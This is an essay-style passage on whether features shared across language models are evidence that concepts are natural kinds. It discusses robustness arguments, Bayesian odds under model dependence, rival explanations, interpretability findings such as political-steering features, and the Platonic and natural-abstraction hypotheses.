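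Weisberg accepts this objection for arbitrary sets of models, but replies that a robust result should be a conditional statement, for example that if predators and prey control each other's numbers, a general pesticide will help the prey. Applying this to a particular orchard requires evidence from that orchard. Lehtinen adds that agreement between models supplies no direct evidence, but models usually have many other consequences, and confirming those can indirectly support the shared result.

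The corresponding claim for language models would be that a capable network that learns to predict human writing will form a feature for cats. Agreement between separately trained models supports this claim quite well. To conclude that "cat" is a natural concept, we also need a reason to think that human writing groups cats together because the world does. We have an excellent reason, but it comes from biology rather than from the agreement between models.

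### Scales that share a calibration weight

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, uses bathroom scales to explain why agreement can be so persuasive. Suppose several scales from different manufacturers and suppliers all show that you weigh 300 pounds. Each might be faulty, but there is no reason to think they share a fault. Your weight would explain the agreement, since it causes every reading. Harris argues that theoretical models are different because nothing in a real population of insects causes an equation to give a particular answer. The truth of the answer therefore does not by itself explain why several equations give it.

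Trained networks are somewhere in between. Unlike the equations, they get their content from data, and real cats are among the causes of what people write about cats. But for language models, the causal path always runs through human writers. The models are like scales from different manufacturers that were all calibrated with the same reference weight. If that weight is wrong, all the scales will be wrong by the same amount, and comparing more of them won't reveal the error. Harris notes that unless we assume there is no systematic error, agreement between scales shows only that the readings aren't due to chance.

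A model's feature for cats does not represent cats as a natural kind, so it can't be right or wrong about that in the way a scale's reading can be right or wrong about your weight. Even a perfectly reliable model would have features for arbitrary human groupings, because it needs them to predict what people write.

### What dependence does to the odds

How strongly a shared feature supports a concept being natural depends heavily on how independent the models are. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of having a certain feature if the concept is natural and a 0.3 chance if it is not. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Finding the feature in one model multiplies the odds that the concept is natural by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Finding it in five independent models multiplies the odds by 3⁵ = 243. If the five models always either all have the feature or all lack it, they count as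 one model and the odds only triple.

Suppose we start with a 10% probability that the concept is natural, or odds of 1 to 9, and that finding the feature in one model triples those odds. Finding it in five independent models would raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. Five completely dependent models would count as one and raise them only to 1 to 3, or 25%.

Real models fall between these two situations. A simple way to describe them is to assume some chance that all five models succeed or fail together, and otherwise treat them as independent.

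| Chance that the five models stand or fall together | Factor by which agreement multiplies the odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 243 |
| 1% | 110 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 3 |

A 10% chance that the models are completely dependent removes most of the evidence a shared feature provides. If the concept isn't natural, five independent models would all have the feature by accident only about 0.24% of the time, so a common cause becomes the most likely explanation even when its prior probability is modest.

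Adding models doesn't solve this. With the same 10% chance of dependence, finding the feature in all of twenty models multiplies the odds that the concept is natural by only about 7. Even if the concept were natural, twenty independent models would all have the feature only 12% of the time, because each can miss it. Perfect agreement among that many models is therefore a sign that something other than the world has made them alike.

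The 0.3 chance of a model finding an unnatural feature matters as much as the models' independence. Any model that reads enough scientific papers will probably learn the code "pone", whether or not it is natural. If the chance of finding an unnatural feature is 0.85 instead, five fully independent models multiply the odds that a feature is natural by only 1.3. Varying the seeds, designs and developers won't lower that chance if the regularity is in all the models' training text.

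The comparison method can weaken the evidence in the same way. Suppose it reports a false match 30% of the time when there is no real one. The chances of a reported match then rise from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.93 and 0.51, and five independent matches multiply the odds by about 20 instead of 243.

### Separating naturalness from its rivals

The value of agreement depends on how well the researchers have excluded other causes. On Schupbach's explanatory account of robustness, evidence is diverse, roughly, when each new result can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left open. A sixth model from another company adds little if it was trained on the same web pages, while a single model trained on something else could add a lot. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) argues that this account has limits when applied to theoretical models, but it is still useful for deciding which networks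 to compare next.

| Rival explanation | Observation that would favour it | Observation that would favour naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text | The feature disappears from models trained on different sources about the same subject | The feature survives a change of sources and conventions |
| Human categories in language | Only learners that receive human words or labels form the feature | Learners that receive unlabelled measurements form it too |
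| Architecture and training | Learners with different built-in biases divide the same data differently | Very different learners divide the data in the same way |
| Method | Untrained networks, or broken pairings, produce the match about as often | The match disappears in those controls |

To test the first explanation, researchers must change the training text without removing the subject. If they delete every mention of cats, the model will lose its cat feature whether or not cats are a natural kind. They could instead train one model on veterinary records and another on novels.

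When language models share a feature, the hardest explanation to exclude is that they all learned a human category from text. Every capable language model surely represents weeds, because gardeners write about them constantly, but weeds are just plants that grow where people don't want them, and they come from many unrelated families. Agreement among language models, however many there are, can't distinguish this kind of category from one like legumes, which are a single botanical family with a common ancestor. A model trained on plant DNA, without names, should group the legumes together and leave the weeds scattered.

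Comparing text models with image models only partly controls for human influence on shared features, since people choose what to photograph. Training on satellite images and medical scans would remove the influence of words and reduce that of human choice, though people still decide where to point the instruments and which patients to scan.

Testing the explanation from architecture requires a learner with different biases. An ordinary image classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but a change too small for people to notice can make it confidently label one a toaster. A team led by Stanislav Fort trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. These were much harder to fool, and the alterations that did fool them made sense to humans. For example, the alteration that changed an elephant's label to "dinosaur" made the animal green and gave it spikes. Both kinds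 of classifier were trained on photographs of the same kinds of things, so how human-like their concepts were depended partly on how they processed the images.

Huh and colleagues suggest that shared representations may also arise because AI researchers tend to aim for systems that reason and perform like people. This aim could lead models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also cite the "hardware lottery", in which designs succeed because they suit the available computer chips. Researchers could look for the first effect by checking whether a shared feature exists before a model is trained as an assistant, though the choice of designs and data would still reflect human aims.

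### Shared features that say little about the world

The clearest cases of features that are shared but unnatural come from tokenizers, such as the word-ending detectors that Wang and colleagues matched between Pythia and Mamba. A tokenizer's vocabulary usually depends on which strings of characters were common in some sample of text. A different tokenizer might split the same words in different places, and the features would then change even though English and the world had not.

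Formatting features persist across tokenizers but disappear when publishing habits change. If two language models both group articles that end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, they have detected a real regularity in web pages, but one unrelated to the articles' subjects.

Both shared and model-specific features matter to how models work. Nandan and colleagues found that GPT-2 was most sensitive to deletions in its first layer, where neurons still respond largely to the surface of text. A word-ending detector may therefore deserve a lot of weight in explaining how a model works but almost none in deciding which concepts are natural.

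Whether formatting is wholly unnatural depends on one's account of kinds. Writing software and habit keep the properties of a numbered list together, so someone who follows Boyd might call it a natural kind of text. The feature would then be natural in a sense, but that would be no reason to think the topics in the list belong together.

### Political features in Qwen and Llama

Conversely, a feature can clearly matter in a model even if no other model has it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment" feature in Qwen3-8B. By steering it up or down, they could switch censorship and pro-government narratives on and off in replies about sensitive Chinese topics. Llama has a feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with it makes Llama claim that the United States is superior, but steering in the opposite direction produced no interpretable change. Jiralerspong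 and Bricken also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

Features found in only one model still help explain what that model does, and their absence from other models is the reason to look for them. An auditor who kept only the features that Qwen and Llama share would discard the explanation for one of the most important differences between their replies.

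The label "exclusive" is less reliable than the steering results. A standard crosscoder trained on the same two models found only one broad Communist Party feature, while the crosscoder with reserved entries found several narrower ones. The crosscoder with reserved entries also produces more false positives, and a feature it isolates may only lack a direct linear counterpart in the other model, rather than being absent from it.

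Jiralerspong and Bricken also found the Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which they compared with GPT-OSS-20B. As its name indicates, DeepSeek's model is built on Qwen3-8B, so it probably inherited the feature. Finding the feature in a second developer's model therefore adds almost no evidence about the world.

What we could learn about the world from these features is a separate question. A large body of writing does follow the party's line, and institutions exist to keep it consistent. Llama was probably trained on some of this writing and may well be able to recognise it. The models therefore probably differ mostly because their developers trained them to say different things, not because one discovered a division that the other missed.

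### The lone model that is right

Sometimes, though, a feature found in only one model may capture a real distinction. Before doctors distinguished type 1 from type 2 diabetes, case reports would still have described thin young patients who declined quickly and older, heavier patients who declined slowly. If five models were trained on those reports and only one separated the two groups, weighting features by how many models share them would wrongly favor the other four.

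The calculation above seems to justify siding with the majority of models. With the same illustrative figures, each model without the feature multiplies the odds that the feature is natural by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. One model with the feature and four without it therefore multiply the odds by about 1/800.

This assumes that researchers would have found the feature in every model that has it. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same small Pythia model shared only 42% of their features. Suppose the chance of detecting an existing feature is 0.4. Then the chance of finding it in any one model is 0.36 if the concept is natural and 0.12 if it is not. Each absence now multiplies the odds by 0.64 / 0.88, or about 0.73, and the one presence still triples them. Together, these factors multiply the odds by about 0.84, so finding the feature in one model out of five barely changes them.

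When detection methods often miss features that are present, failing to find a feature in a model is almost no evidence that the model lacks it. Missed features don't weaken the evidence from genuine matches, although false matches do. Shared features therefore deserve more weight as evidence for naturalness than model-specific features, which are only weak evidence against it.

Huh and colleagues argue that larger models are more likely to reach the best representation. If they are right, the strongest model should be the first to acquire some natural concepts, and for a while the only one, so a feature found only in that model deserves more weight than one found only in the weakest. Better evidence would come from retraining the strongest model with another seed, or checking whether the distinction the feature draws predicts something outside the text. In the diabetes case, doctors could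 have tested whether the two groups responded differently to insulin.

### The case for a single reality

Huh and colleagues give shared structure the most weight. They relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth. Their best evidence is the variety of systems that agree. Besides comparing representations of images and text, they cite Moschella and colleagues, who in 2022 joined a text encoder trained in one language to a decoder trained in another without training a layer to connect them. They also cite studies that found similarities between artificial networks and brains. If they are right that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way", most model-specific features are signs of too little data or capacity.

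The English and French result makes it less likely that shared sentences explain the agreement, but speakers of the two languages live in similar houses and eat similar food. Brains and networks also learn from similar scenes, and Huh and colleagues cite evidence that training data strongly affects how closely the two match.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that larger models will exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. This prediction shows a weakness in the paper's argument, because the models would be converging on the data. They would also be converging on the world only if the data recorded it without much loss or distortion, a condition the paper itself states when it predicts that larger models will make fewer false statements.

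Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect models to agree even before anyone compares them, because a few numbers, such as an apple's position and speed, are enough for most predictions. On this account, whether a concept is natural depends on how much it summarises. The number of models that have it is only indirect evidence, so a feature found in one model could be more natural than a feature shared by a hundred.

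Critics reply that Wentworth shows what follows mathematically if such summaries exist, but not that the important concepts are such summaries. They question even his favourite example, a gas, because its calculated entropy depends on the size of the cells into which a physicist divides its possible states. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since for a fixed number of particles, changing the cell size adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the temperature unchanged.

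Their point about temperature itself is more serious. In a gas of molecules, temperature corresponds to the molecules' average kinetic energy, but it can't be that in radiation. Temperature seems to correspond to no single microscopic property. A defender can answer that it is a more natural summary because it works for both molecules and light, and this seems right to the extent that the same laws govern temperature in both.

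### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2026, accepts that learners form similar concepts but denies that this similarity is automatically evidence about the world. It draws an analogy to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies, despite having very different ancestors, because they all needed to swim fast. But that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, look nothing like sharks. Similarly, learners may form the same concepts because they face similar data and similar pressures to compress it, and they might form others if those conditions changed.

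One way to grade shared features is by how much learners must have in common to develop them. Any learner in our universe would probably need arithmetic, geometry and the idea of a lasting object. One that acts at a human scale would probably also distinguish liquids, containers and obstacles. "Chair", "money" and "promise" may require human data. Agreement between language models cannot show which of these groups a concept belongs to, because the models share all of these conditions.

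Supporters of the hypothesis care about it mainly because of moral concepts. If a model's idea of goodness is natural in the strong sense, training a more capable model on human data might produce the same idea. If it is only convergent, it could match the human idea in ordinary cases but differ from it under strong optimisation, much as image classifiers that recognise apples can mistake an altered apple for a toaster.

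For some concepts, the two hypotheses describe the same thing, just as wings evolved several times because the laws of flight allow few other solutions, which makes their convergence a fact about the world. For other concepts, the learners may agree because they share an arbitrary standard of closeness. A very dark red and a very dark green are close together if we describe colours by their amounts of red, green and blue light, but far apart if we describe them by hue. SAE features depend on this choice because they are directions in a particular space, while natural latents do not, because renaming the colours does not change any probabilities.

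The weaker hypothesis also has the drawback that it can accommodate almost any result, since any agreement or disagreement between models can be explained by how similar the pressures on them were. To be useful, it has to specify in advance which conditions matter for which concepts, as the experiment with several resolutions did for one change to image classifiers.

### A world at human scale

A more sceptical critique of universality comes from the philosophy of physics. On this view, models converge on the world as it appears at human scale, through human instruments and human writing. Physics itself uses different theories at different scales, and they do not always fit together smoothly. Light behaves like rays in everyday life, but ray theory predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that sunlight makes at the bottom of a cup. Physicists need wave theory to describe the light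 there, and even then the pattern is easiest to understand using both theories. If knowledge at different scales fits together this badly, a learner given more data might end up with a patchwork of representations rather than a single final one.

The critics expect that other systems of concepts exist. A model trained only on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might not need concepts of ordinary objects. Combining satellite images, scans and protein structures would not settle the question, because people also chose the instruments and what to measure.

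The instruments do reflect human choices, but that doesn't make the results a human creation. People built telescopes and particle detectors to go beyond their senses, and some of what they found contradicted their theories. The alternative systems of concepts are also a conjecture until someone trains a model that uses them and compares it with the others. The critics accept that models may agree on human-scale subjects, so their argument hardly affects "cat", since a concept can follow a real division at one scale even if it is useless at another. Their argument does affect the claim that all capable learners, whatever they learn from, are approaching the same representation.

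### Overlapping Umwelten and shared purposes

Koepke and colleagues describe text and image models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A tick's consists largely of differences in warmth, and a bat's of echoes. Koepke and colleagues also mention the psychologists James Gibson, who thought that what an organism can do shapes what it perceives, and Eleanor Rosch, who argued that categories form around typical examples, not a single ideal. These ideas fit their results on broad and fine agreement.

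Some of the difference between image and language models may come from missing information rather than a different way of seeing. A language model can't learn to arrange cars by pose from captions that leave out which way the cars face. Different ways of seeing can also reveal natural concepts. A tick and a bat live in the same world, and if both detected the same division through such different senses, their independent agreement would be unusually good evidence that the division is natural. A feature that only one of them detects is just as real, since the warmth that guides the tick is there whether or not a bat detects it. On this view, a detail that only image models represent deserves more weight than one that only a single seed of one image model represents.

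Pragmatists about kinds hold that categories are good or bad only for some purpose. They can easily explain why language models share features, because all the models learn to predict what people write. They can also accept "weed" as a good kind for a gardener without deciding whether it is natural in some deeper sense. On this view, a model-specific feature is no worse than a shared one if it serves that model's purpose.

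A category that people form for one purpose often works for others. Farmers value legumes because most of them enrich the soil, botanists recognise them by their flowers and pods, and geneticists group them by common descent, yet all three arrive at much the same plants. A real division among plants can explain this agreement, but a shared purpose cannot.

The closest test with models is Park's experiment with cities, in which models with no task in common became more alike when each learned more tasks. This supports the idea of a shared structure behind the different purposes, although a pragmatist could object that every task was about geometry. A stronger test would compare models whose purposes differ as much as the farmer's and the geneticist's.
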